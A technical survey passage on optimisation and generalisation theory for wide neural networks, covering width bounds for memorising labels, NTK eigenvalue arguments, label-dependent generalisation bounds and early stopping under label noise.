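In January 2022, Bowman and Montúfar's *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks* cited both of these papers and gave n² neurons as the best known width for fitting arbitrary labels with the squared loss. That figure is an accurate summary only if the conditions are stated too, since Song and Yang's general bound for ReLU networks is still n⁴/λ0⁴.

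### Training the output layer as well

The next reduction came from training both layers. In *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) proved that about n^1.5 parameters, or n^1.5/d neurons, are enough for smooth activations. If d is at least about √n, a width proportional to n is enough.

Training the output weights adds a second Gram matrix, which contains the inner products of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Song and colleagues initialize the two layers at scales whose product is at most about 1/√(dm). This keeps the initial outputs small while the eigenvalues of the second matrix grow with the width. Small changes to the output weights then correct large errors, so the weights move less during training.

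They also remove a weakness in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem, whose failure probability contains a 1/n term that more width does not reduce. But they assume that the inputs are generic, as random points are, and that the labels are scaled so that their squares add up to at most 1. They also assume, without proving it, that the output weights stay bounded throughout training.

The table compares the bounds for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. The last column sets λ0, logarithms and all constants to 1, so it shows only how the formulas scale.

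| Theorem | Inputs | Activation | Neurons | n = 1,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | No two parallel | ReLU | n⁶/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | No two parallel | ReLU | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹² |
| Song and Yang | Random | ReLU | n⁴/d² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Random | ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Random | Smooth | n²/d | 10⁴ |
| Song and colleagues | Generic | Smooth | n^1.5/d | 316 |
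| Parameter count | Any | Any | n/d | 10 |

For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, n²/d is about a million neurons and n^1.5/d is about 4,750. The second figure is about nine times the 512 neurons that Zhang and colleagues used, but the comparison is rough because photographs are not random points and the theorem's constants are unknown.

### Linear width, and what it assumes

When training changes only the output weights, a width of about n is enough. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that n/λ_out neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors, where λ_out is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix for the output weights. It is harder to prove this when training also changes the hidden layers.

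Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, proved global convergence for deep networks in which one layer has n neurons and the others have constant width. Their proof does not cover the ReLU, but Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, found a simple argument that does. Adding the other layers' Gram matrices cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue, so only the Gram matrix for the output weights has to stay invertible. That matrix depends only on the activations of the last hidden layer. Because a ReLU's output changes continuously even where its slope jumps, Nguyen does not have to count how many neurons switch on or off.

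Nguyen's theorem needs only n neurons in the last hidden layer, but it requires specially chosen starting weights. The output weights start at zero, and a large factor β multiplies all the others. In a two-layer network, this makes the hidden activations β times larger, so output weights of size about 1/β can fit the labels. The hidden weights receive gradients proportional to these small output weights, so they barely move, and training is close to training the output layer alone.

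The theorems require more width when the network starts from an ordinary random initialization. Nguyen's bound for two-layer networks is n² neurons, assuming random inputs in a sufficiently high dimension. For deeper networks, the bound on the last hidden layer is n³ neurons times the cube of the input dimension d or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. This bound is usually described as cubic, which is accurate only if both d and the other layers' width are tiny powers of n. If d = √n and the other layers are no wider than d, the bound is n^4.5.

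Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019) claimed in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks* that linear width is enough for a two-layer network to fit its training data with a modified form of gradient descent. Their theorem cannot hold as stated when the number of examples n exceeds the input dimension d. It sets no minimum distance between inputs, so it would cover two identical inputs with labels 1 and −1, which no function can fit. The proof trains a substitute network with a separate input coordinate for each example, then converts its weights for use in the original network. This conversion preserves the predictions only if the n inputs are linearly independent, which is impossible when n exceeds d.

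### What keeps λ0 away from zero

Most of these bounds are only as good as the available lower bound on λ0. For random inputs, a power series shows why λ0 stays large. Write G for the table of inner products xᵢ · xⱼ. Expanding the formula for H∞ gives

H∞ = (1/4) G + (1/2π) G⁽²⁾ + (1/12π) G⁽⁴⁾ + …,

where G⁽ᵏ⁾ raises each entry of G to the power k. All coefficients are positive, and none of the matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so λ0 is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of any single term.

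Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use the second term. Each of its entries, (xᵢ · xⱼ)², is the inner product of two lists, one of all products of two coordinates of xᵢ and the other of the same products for xⱼ. Such a list has d(d + 1)/2 different entries, so n lists can be linearly independent only if n is at most d(d + 1)/2. This is why they require n to be at most a constant times d². Larger datasets require a higher power of xᵢ · xⱼ.

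When the dimension d is large, two random inputs have an inner product of about 1/√d. High powers of these inner products almost vanish, while the diagonal entries stay at 1, so the higher terms of the series approach multiples of the identity matrix. The coefficients from the second power upwards add up to 1/4, so λ0 stays at about 1/4 or above as long as n is much smaller than d². When n is much larger than d² but much smaller than d⁴, λ0 falls only to about 1/4 − 1/(2π), or 0.09. The series has no odd powers above the first, which is the algebraic reason a ReLU network without biases cannot represent waves like cos 3θ.

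For arbitrary inputs, the required width can be much larger. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's lower bound on λ0 is φ/(100n²), which has the same form as Zou and Gu's. With 1,000 inputs and φ = 0.1, the bound is 10⁻⁹, so 1/λ0⁴ could be as large as 10³⁶, far more than the factor of 10⁶ between n⁶ and n⁴.

Karhadkar and colleagues' eigenvalue bound contains no factor of n. In ten dimensions with φ = 0.1, it gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an unspecified constant. It applies to networks that train both layers, so one cannot simply insert it into theorems about the hidden layer. But it suggests that weak eigenvalue bounds account for much of the very large width the theorems require for arbitrary inputs.

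For deep ReLU networks with random inputs, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar (2021) proved lower bounds that require only one layer to have about n neurons. Nguyen's result for random starting weights relies on one of these bounds.

### Down to about n parameters

A finite network's Gram matrix can be invertible even when the network is close to the smallest possible size. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, study two-layer networks with random inputs, where n and d are polynomially related. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the hidden layer's Gram matrix stays away from zero once md is much larger than n. The network's linear approximation around its starting weights can then fit any labels. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, extend this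 result to deep networks with about n parameters and only about √n neurons, and use it to prove a guarantee for gradient descent.

Daniely (2020), in *Neural networks learning and memorization with (almost) no overparameterization*, shows that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network can memorise n random examples in d dimensions, with random labels, using about n/d neurons, up to logarithms. This is close to the minimum width given by counting parameters. The result is weaker than the others because it doesn't cover arbitrary labels, which can align with the kernel direction that training fits most slowly. Random labels almost never do.

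More recent work describes the whole set of eigenvalues near this limit. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, let n grow in proportion to md, with random inputs and a width proportional to d. The formula is simplest for output signs of ±1 and an odd activation function such as tanh. With r = n/(md), almost all eigenvalues then lie between

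c(1 − √r)² and c(1 + √r)²,

where c is a constant that depends on the activation. With four hidden weights per example, they lie between c/4 and 9c/4. With one weight per example, the lower end reaches zero. This matches the boundary that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi saw in their experiments. But "almost all" leaves room for a few smaller eigenvalues, so the result is not a lower bound on λ0. It also excludes the ReLU, whose slope jumps.

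### Logistic loss: one good direction instead of n

Reviews of these bounds, such as the one in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), list required widths from n⁶/λ0⁴ down to a power of log n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved the smallest of these for classification in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, but their result does not show that so small a width is enough to memorise noise.

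Their network is the same as Du and colleagues', but the labels are +1 or −1 and the loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))). Du and colleagues' squared loss requires the predictions to reach n exact values, so K has to be invertible. With the logistic loss, each prediction only has to move far enough to the correct side of zero, so it is enough to have one direction in which moving the weights pushes every prediction toward its correct side.

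The margin γ measures how good that direction is. Take a rule v that assigns to every possible starting weight vector w a movement v(w) of length at most 1. The rule achieves margin γ if, for every example i,

yᵢ · E[ v(w) · xᵢ, counted only when w · xᵢ > 0 ] ≥ γ,

where E is the average over random w. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the average loss over the course of training falls to ε if the width is at least

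65,536 · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸.

For fixed γ, the required width grows only as the logarithm of n. The loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, so outputs of size about ln(1/ε) are enough to reduce it to about ε.

With random labels, however, γ must be small. A rule's margin cannot exceed its average margin over the examples, which is at most √(yᵀH∞y)/n. For random signs, the off-diagonal terms of yᵀH∞y average to zero, leaving the sum of the diagonal, n/2. The average of γ² over random labels is therefore at most 1/(2n). Ji and Telgarsky state a tighter upper bound on the margin, 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, but its constant cannot be right for all inputs, because the quantity they bound equals the larger value 1/√(2n) for every labelling when the inputs are perpendicular.

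With γ² = 1/(2n), the factor 1/γ⁸ is 16n⁴, the same as Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴ at the largest possible λ0. For 1,000 examples, this factor is 1.6 × 10¹³. With δ = 0.1 and ε small enough that the network classifies every example correctly, the remaining factors raise the width to about 2 × 10²⁰.

The width bound can grow much more slowly with the number of points when the labels are structured. In one of Ji and Telgarsky's examples, there are 2^d points and the label depends only on which of the first two coordinates is nonzero. The margin is at least 1/(60d), so doubling the number of points adds one to d and hardly changes the bound, whereas doubling it with random labels multiplies the bound by 16. Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable in this type of proof. In the same example, if the width is below √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least 1/2 the gradients at initialization cannot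 separate even four of the points.

### Guarantees for networks of any width

Two results from 2026 relax the width requirement by proving something weaker than zero loss. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers networks of any width and depth with smooth activations, trained from any starting point on any dataset. It proves that the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps falls at least as fast as 1/T^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. This does not imply that the loss approaches zero, which is impossible on some datasets the theorem covers, such as those where identical inputs have conflicting labels.

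*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires one very wide block near the output and lets the weights move far from their initial values. Gradient descent then approaches the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero. Outside an exceptional set, every such point is a global minimum, but the theorem does not guarantee that training avoids that set.

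## Why random labels are fitted more slowly and carry no guarantee on new data

Du and colleagues' two-layer theorem guarantees the same speed for every set of labels, because its rate depends only on λ0. But Zhang and colleagues found that networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones, and that only networks trained on true labels predict well on new data. In 2019, Arora and colleagues explained both differences for the same two-layer ReLU network by using all the eigenvalues of H∞ instead of only the smallest.

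### How each part of the error shrinks

Arora and colleagues multiply the random starting weights by a small number κ, so the network's outputs start close to zero and the starting error is almost exactly the label vector y. Suppose for now that the Gram matrix equals H∞ throughout training. A gradient descent step of size η then adds ηH∞(y − u(k)) to the predictions u(k), which leaves the error

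y − u(k+1) = (I − ηH∞)(y − u(k)).

Starting from u(0) = 0, the error after k steps is (I − ηH∞)ᵏy. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of H∞, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Each step multiplies the part of the error along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, so after k steps that part has shrunk by a factor of **(1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ**. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the squares of the parts add up:

‖y − u(k)‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ · y)².

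This is the discrete version of the exponential decay under gradient flow. With η = 0.001, a part with eigenvalue 100 falls to 1% of its starting size in 44 steps. A part with eigenvalue 1 takes about 4,600 steps, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 about 460,000.

Arora and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the length of a wide enough network's error vector is within ε of the length this formula predicts at every step. The inputs must have length 1, the labels must lie between −1 and 1, and λ0 must be positive. The step size can be at most a constant times λ0/n², κ at most a constant times εδ/√n, and the width must be at least a constant times n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²). At the largest permitted κ, the required width is of order n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴).

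This width is larger than Du and colleagues' n⁶/λ0⁴, and unlike theirs it depends on ε, because the theorem gives the loss at each step, not just an upper bound. A small κ also makes the proof harder because it brings the neurons' weighted sums closer to zero at the start, so a given movement of the weights switches more neurons on or off.

### True, random and worst-case labels

If all labels are +1 or −1, the label vector y has squared length n whether the labels are true or random, so only its direction can differ. For random signs, the expected value of (vᵢ · y)² is 1 for every eigenvector vᵢ, because the cross terms average to zero and the squared coordinates of vᵢ add up to 1. Random labels therefore put as much weight, on average, on the slowest directions as on the fastest.

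True labels tend to align with the fast directions. For a vector v of length 1, vᵀH∞v is large if v gives the same sign to similar inputs, which are pairs with large kernel values. The true labels do this if images in the same class resemble each other more than images in different classes.

For example, suppose each of two classes has 5,000 images. Let the kernel be 0.5 for an image with itself, 0.2 for two images in the same class and 0.1 for two images in different classes. The vector of true labels is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 500.3. The vector of all ones has eigenvalue 1,500.3, and the other 9,998 eigenvalues are all 0.3. With η = 0.001, gradient descent fits the true labels to 99% in 7 steps. Random labels lie almost entirely in the directions with eigenvalue 0.3, so fitting them equally well takes about 15,000 steps.

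Arora and colleagues checked the prediction on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled the classes +1 and −1. The network had 10,000 hidden neurons. They trained only the hidden layer, using all examples in every step, with η = 0.001 and κ = 0.01.

On both datasets, the eigenvalues of H∞ fell off quickly. The true labels had their largest projections on the top eigenvectors, while the projections of random labels were nearly uniform. The loss fell fastest with true labels and more slowly with random ones. It fell extremely slowly when Arora and colleagues used the eigenvector for λ0 as the labels, which is the worst case.

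These settings are far from what the theorem requires. With 10,000 examples, λ0/n² is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ and n⁸ is 10³². The experiments therefore support the predicted order of the three speeds, but in a network the proof does not cover.

Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured how closely true labels align with the kernel. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with five layers, on CIFAR-10 and computed the kernel's eigenvectors on 500 batches of 100 images. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, (vᵢ · y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ² throughout training. For random labels, the expected value of (vᵢ · y)² would be the same at every eigenvalue.

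The case of two inputs a small angle θ apart shows where the square comes from. The smaller eigenvalue λ is then proportional to θ. If similar inputs also have similar labels, the two labels differ by at most a constant times θ, so their squared projection on the slow eigenvector is at most of order θ², or λ². Random labels need not satisfy this bound because they can give opposite signs to nearly identical inputs.

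Marreddy and Liu's networks did not start with outputs near zero, so their starting error was not simply y. Its squared projections were roughly proportional to λᵢ instead of λᵢ². Substituting λᵢ for the squared projections in the formula for the error gives a loss proportional to

Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ.

For a five-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this curve closely matched the actual loss, while the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed almost flat. But the theorem assumes the alignment, so it does not apply to arbitrary labels.

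Zhang and colleagues observed a slowdown of a small constant factor, far less than the factor of about 2,000 in the two-class example. Unlike the labels in that example, real labels have some weight on many eigenvectors, so the last part of their error also shrinks slowly.

### How far the weights travel

The eigenvalues also determine how far the weights must move to fit the labels. Let J again be the table of gradients, and suppose that it stays constant and that JJᵀ = H∞. Moving the weights by Δ then changes the predictions by JΔ.

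Each eigenvector vᵢ has a matching direction in the space of weights, Jᵀvᵢ/√λᵢ, which has length 1. Moving one unit in this direction changes the predictions by √λᵢ vᵢ. To fit the part of the labels along vᵢ, the weights must therefore move a distance of |vᵢ · y|/√λᵢ. The matching directions are perpendicular, so the squared distances add up to

Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ = yᵀH∞⁻¹y.

The weights thus end at a distance of √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) from their starting point. Gradient descent moves them only in these n directions, so no shorter movement would fit the labels. In the two-class example, the distance is about 4.5 for the true labels and 183 for typical random ones.

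For an actual network, Arora and colleagues prove that the total distance the weights move is at most √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y) plus terms that become small when κ is small and the width is large enough. Unlike the movement of a single neuron, this total does not shrink as the width grows.

### From distance to test error

Gradient descent can fit any assignment of ±1 labels, so a single bound on test error for all the functions it can reach is useless. Arora and colleagues instead group these functions by how far their weights are from initialization.

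Consider all networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the start. In the linear approximation, the best agreement that any of them can reach with random signs σᵢ is

(B/n) · ‖Σᵢ σᵢgᵢ‖,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the prediction on xᵢ, apart from a contribution of the starting network that averages to zero. The expected squared length of the sum is Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖². Each term is about 1/2, because about half the neurons are on for any input. The Rademacher complexity of this group is therefore at most about B/√(2n).

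For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, a standard theorem bounds the average loss on new data by the training loss plus twice the complexity, plus a small term for chance. The training loss is close to zero after fitting. With B = √(yᵀH∞⁻¹y), twice the complexity is

**√(2yᵀH∞⁻¹y/n).**

The distance B depends on the labels, so the group cannot be chosen before seeing the data. The proof therefore applies the standard theorem to B = 1, 2, 3 and so on at once, then uses the smallest group that contains the trained network. This increases the small term by only a logarithmic factor, to order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n).

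The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ under these assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, with inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1.
- With probability at least 1 − δ/3, a sample of n examples has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ0 > 0.
- The starting scale κ is at most a constant times λ0δ/n.
- The width is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ.
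- Training lasts for at least a constant times log(n/δ)/(ηλ0) steps.

Arora and colleagues do not state the polynomial explicitly. The error terms in their proof are small enough at a width of about n¹⁰/(λ0⁸δ⁶), which is even larger than the theorem on training speed requires. The bound does not contain the width, and anyone can compute its main term from the training data without training a network. For labels of +1 and −1, the bound also applies to the share of new inputs that the network misclassifies.

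### Random signs and a linear rule

For random signs, every (vᵢ · y)² has an expected value of 1, so the expected value of yᵀH∞⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ, the trace of H∞⁻¹. The eigenvalues of H∞ average 1/2, and the average of the reciprocals of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of their average, so the trace of H∞⁻¹ is at least 2n. Inserting this value gives

√(2 · 2n/n) = 2.

A bound of 2 on an error rate guarantees nothing, however many examples there are, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. No valid bound could be below 1/2 here, since no method can predict random signs with a lower error rate.

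Now suppose the labels follow a linear rule, y = β · x, where β has length 1. One way to produce these outputs is to move each weight vector wᵣ by 2aᵣβ/√m. The output on x then changes by 2β · x times the share of neurons that are on for x. In a very wide network this share is 1/2, so the change is β · x. Each of the m neurons moves a distance of 2/√m, so the total distance is 2. Because yᵀH∞⁻¹y is the square of the shortest distance that fits the labels, it is at most 4.

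Arora and colleagues' theorem gives the looser value 9, which fits a pattern that also covers other functions. With this value, the main term of the bound is at most √(18/n), or 0.1 for 1,800 examples. With the value 4, which their proof also gives, 800 examples are enough for 0.1. Both bounds also include a small term for chance.

The same theorem covers even powers of β · x. For a power p, the distance is at most 3p if β has length 1. The distance for a sum of such functions is at most the sum of their distances, so the bound also covers quadratic functions and smooth functions such as cos(β · x) − 1. The theorem does not cover odd powers above the first, for the same reason that a ReLU network without biases cannot represent cos 3θ on the circle.

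### When only some labels are random

Arora and colleagues also replaced various fractions of the training and test labels with random signs and trained until the loss converged. The main term of the bound rose with the fraction of random labels and closely followed the trend of the test error.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) extends the bound to deep ReLU networks in which all layers train. It replaces H∞ with K, the Gram matrix for all layers, and multiplies the main term by the number of layers and logarithmic factors. Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) for a five-layer network on the MNIST digits 3 and 8 while flipping increasing fractions of the labels. This value rose steadily and could exceed 1 when half the labels were flipped, which makes them purely random. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that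 uses each example only once, so it applies even if the network does not fit the noise.

The measure tracks changes in the test error much better than it predicts the error's size. If each label is replaced by a random sign with probability p, it equals (1 − p) times the true label, plus noise with mean zero and variance p(2 − p). The noise adds p(2 − p) times the trace of H∞⁻¹ to the expected value of yᵀH∞⁻¹y. Since the trace is at least 2n, substituting this expected value into the main term gives at least 2√(p(2 − p)) for any inputs.

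The table compares this minimum with the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the true class, when the test labels are equally noisy.

| Labels replaced by random signs | Main term of the bound, at least | Error of a perfect classifier on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 5% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.96 | 40% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 50% |

With more than about 13% random labels, the bound guarantees nothing. More data does not help, because the minimum does not depend on n.

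A single wrong label can have the same effect. Two inputs 1 degree apart with labels 1 and −1 contribute about 700 to yᵀH∞⁻¹y, and adding other examples cannot reduce the total. With 1,000 examples, the main term is therefore at least 1.18, even if all the other labels are easy to fit.

A classifier can still do well in such cases. In the two-class example with 10% random labels, the main term is about 1.13. But if new images have the same kernel values as the training images, the fitted kernel model assigns almost all of them to their true class, because the noise averages out over 5,000 images per class. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) reports a similar result from experiments with the Laplace kernel. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the model that fitted every label had nearly the lowest possible error.

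The problem extends to other bounds based on the size of the fitted function. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*, found that when a kernel method fits noisy labels, most available bounds grow without limit as the dataset grows.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, note that Arora and colleagues' bound becomes vacuous under independent label noise. They also prove a more general limitation for linear regression that fits the data with the shortest possible weight vector. Their result covers bounds on the excess error (the error above the best possible) that depend only on the fitted model, the number of examples n and the permitted failure probability. If such a bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and does not worsen too quickly with more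 data, it stays above a fixed constant for some distributions on which the true excess error falls as 1/√n.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, the inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set, so the model has already fitted noisy labels for many of the test inputs. In the second, new inputs never coincide with training inputs, and the fitted noise adds little test error. Once repeated inputs are merged, the two kinds of training set look the same and lead to the same fitted models. A bound that is valid in the first situation must therefore be too high in the second. In linear regression, the counterpart of yᵀH∞⁻¹y is the squared length of the fitted weight vector, so the result applies to bounds based on it. A bound can avoid this limitation only with assumptions about the distribution of the inputs.

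Another option is to avoid fitting the noise. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) adds a regulariser during training. The resulting bound on the error for clean data depends on the clean labels instead of the noisy ones, but it includes an extra factor that can grow slowly with n. Stopping training early also limits how much noise the network fits, because it fits noise more slowly than clean labels.

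### The kernel and the trained network

yᵀH∞⁻¹y depends only on the inputs and labels, so it describes a trained network only if the network's own kernel stays close to H∞. This is doubtful even in Arora and colleagues' experiments. For 10,000 random labels, the expected squared distance the weights move is at least 20,000, or 2 for each of the 10,000 neurons, which means a typical neuron would have to move about 1.4. With κ = 0.01 and 784 pixels per MNIST image, its weight vector started with a length of only about 0.28, so the kernel could hardly have stayed constant.

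The agreement with the test error is evidence that the measure captures something about the data. But Marreddy and Liu point out that fixed-kernel theories leave out feature learning, which many researchers consider central to the success of deep networks. A practical network may predict well on data for which yᵀH∞⁻¹y is large.

### Faster rates in 2025 and 2026

Arora and colleagues' bound falls as 1/√n if yᵀH∞⁻¹y stays constant as n grows. For classification with the logistic loss, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* improved the dependence on n in 2025. It assumes that the kernel separates the classes with a margin γ, which Ji and Telgarsky used for two-layer networks. For a network with D hidden layers and width about D¹⁶/γ⁸, the expected loss on new data is then at most of order D⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors.

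Ji and Telgarsky's bound for two-layer networks was of order 1/(γ²√n). If we ignore constants and logarithms and set γ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 at a million examples, while 1/(γ²n) does so at 1,000. In deep networks, the factor D⁶, which is 729 for three hidden layers, offsets part of this gain.

The new rate gives no useful guarantee for random labels either. In a two-layer network, the average of γ² over random labels is at most 1/(2n). Substituting 1/(2n) for γ² in the rate 1/(nγ²) gives 2, the same value as in Arora and colleagues' bound.

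The 2025 paper also objects that λ0 > 0 is a strong assumption because λ0 tends to zero as the dataset grows. λ0 is still positive for any finite dataset without parallel inputs, but its decrease makes the required width grow faster than the powers of n alone.

For regression, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, removed assumptions about the Gram matrix altogether. They bound the excess error of deep ReLU networks trained with gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent by a constant times

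n^(−2β/(2β + c)).

Here β > 0 measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and c, between 0 and 1, measures the capacity of the kernel's functions. The sum 2β + c must exceed 1. With β = 1 and c = 1/2, for example, the excess error falls as n^(−0.8). No method can guarantee a faster rate under these conditions, and kernel methods were already known to reach this one. The required width is polynomial in the depth, the number of examples and the input dimension, whereas an earlier analysis of deep networks for regression required a width exponential in the depth.

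This guarantee allows noisy labels because it compares the network's error with that of the best possible predictor, not with zero. It applies after a suitable number of training steps, not after the network has fitted every label. If the labels are random signs, the best predictor outputs zero everywhere, so a network that comes close to it outputs values near zero, which don't predict the labels.

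## Stopping early when some labels are wrong

Gradient descent tends to fit shared patterns before noise, so when only some labels are wrong, there may be a period when a network reproduces the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones. Stopping training then would keep the network from fitting the errors. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that two-layer networks go through such a period if the inputs form tight clusters. In 2026, however, researchers reported deep networks that perform almost as well when trained until they fit every random label as when stopped early.

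### Clustered data

Li and colleagues assume that the inputs have length 1 and fall into q clusters of roughly equal size, with every input within distance r of its cluster's centre. Each class is labelled with a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class can contain several clusters. On a circle, for example, clusters at the top and bottom could form one class and those at the left and right another, in which case no straight line would separate the classes.

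In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the examples then receive the label of another class. The theorem holds for any choice of examples and wrong labels within this limit, including a malicious one.

The network and its training are as in Du and colleagues' theorem, but with a smooth activation function and equal numbers of positive and negative output signs. Write λ for the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix of the q cluster centres, and ‖C‖ for the largest singular value of the table of centres. Apart from constants and logarithms, the theorem requires:

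- a corrupted fraction ρ of at most δ/8 in each cluster (here the constant is exact);
- a cluster radius r of at most δλ²/q²;
- a width m of at least q²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴;
- a step size of q/(n‖C‖²) and a stopping time of ‖C‖²/λ steps.

With high probability, the stopped network then correctly classifies every input within r of a centre, meaning its output is closer to the label of the input's true class than to any other label. This includes the training examples with wrong labels.

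Since ‖C‖² lies between 1 and q, the required width grows at most as q⁴/λ⁴ and does not depend on the number of examples. Unlike in the proofs that a network fits every label, the network here can have far fewer parameters than examples, because it only has to learn one value per cluster.

With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the gap δ is 2, so the theorem allows a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, δ is 2/9 and the limit falls to 1/36, or about 2.8%.

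### The average label comes first

Suppose that a cluster contains 100 copies of the same input. The true label is 1, but 10 of the copies have the label −1. Identical inputs have identical gradients, so the 100 examples share one prediction, which 90 of them push towards 1 and 10 towards −1. The pushes balance at the average label,

(90 − 10)/100 = 0.8.

This is closer to 1 than to −1, so the network classifies all 100 examples correctly, including the 10 with wrong labels. It can never fit the wrong labels, so there is no need to stop early, as Li and colleagues prove for r = 0.

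The same reasoning explains the limit δ/8. Changing a fraction ρ of the labels, each by at most 2, moves a cluster's average by at most 2ρ. The proof allows another 2ρ of error for incomplete training, so the prediction is within 4ρ of the true label. The nearest class label is the right one as long as this error is below δ/2, which is guaranteed when ρ < δ/8.

For labels of ±1, the average label in a cluster keeps the right sign until half the labels are wrong, so a limit of a quarter is cautious. With more than two classes whose labels are numbers on a line, the average can be nearest to the wrong class's label when far fewer labels are wrong. For example, if the classes have the labels −1, 0 and 1, and 30% of the examples in a cluster whose correct label is −1 are labelled 1 instead, the average is −0.4. The nearest class label is then 0, which no example in the cluster has.

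In real data, the inputs in a cluster differ slightly. Suppose the kernel is 0.5 for an input with itself and 0.49 for any two different inputs in the cluster, as in an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network when the inputs are about 3.3 degrees apart. The 100-by-100 Gram matrix then has eigenvalue 49.01 in the direction that changes all predictions equally and 0.01 in the other 99 directions. Under gradient flow from predictions of zero, all 100 predictions reach about 0.79 by t = 0.1. The predictions on the 10 mislabelled examples stay positive until about t = 59, so a network stopped between these times classifies all 10 correctly.

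### How far the weights must move to fit an error

In the same example, the weights must move much further to fit the errors. The average contributes 64 of the label vector's squared length of 100, and the deviations from it contribute 36. Dividing each part's length by the square root of its eigenvalue, as before, gives a movement of about 1.1 for the average (8/√49.01) and 60 for the deviations (6/√0.01).

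Li and colleagues prove a version of this for actual networks. When two inputs are at most r apart and their labels differ by at least δ, then with high probability any weights that fit both labels lie at least a constant times δ/r from their random starting values, apart from a small correction. This bound applies to all weights within a distance of order √m from the start. Weights outside that range have also moved far, so fitting both labels requires a large movement in any case. The stopped network's weights have moved at most about √(q/λ), plus a term proportional to r and to the number of steps.

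They also argue that more wrong labels force the weights to move farther, but the evidence for this is weaker because their lemma bounds the size of the final weights, not their distance from the starting weights. With s wrong labels in a cluster, this size must be at least √s · δ/(5r) if the activation's slope is at most 1. Random starting weights already have a size of about √(md), which is 141 for m = 1,000 neurons and d = 20 input coordinates. With 10 wrong labels and δ = 2, the lemma implies some movement only if r is below about 0.009.

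### Early stopping on images

To test early stopping on MNIST, Li and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on 50,000 images. It had 4.8 million parameters, or 96 per image. They replaced various fractions of the labels with random digits. After 200 passes, the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped after a few passes, test accuracy stayed high. Even with half the labels replaced, the stopped network assigned almost all the training images to their true digits.

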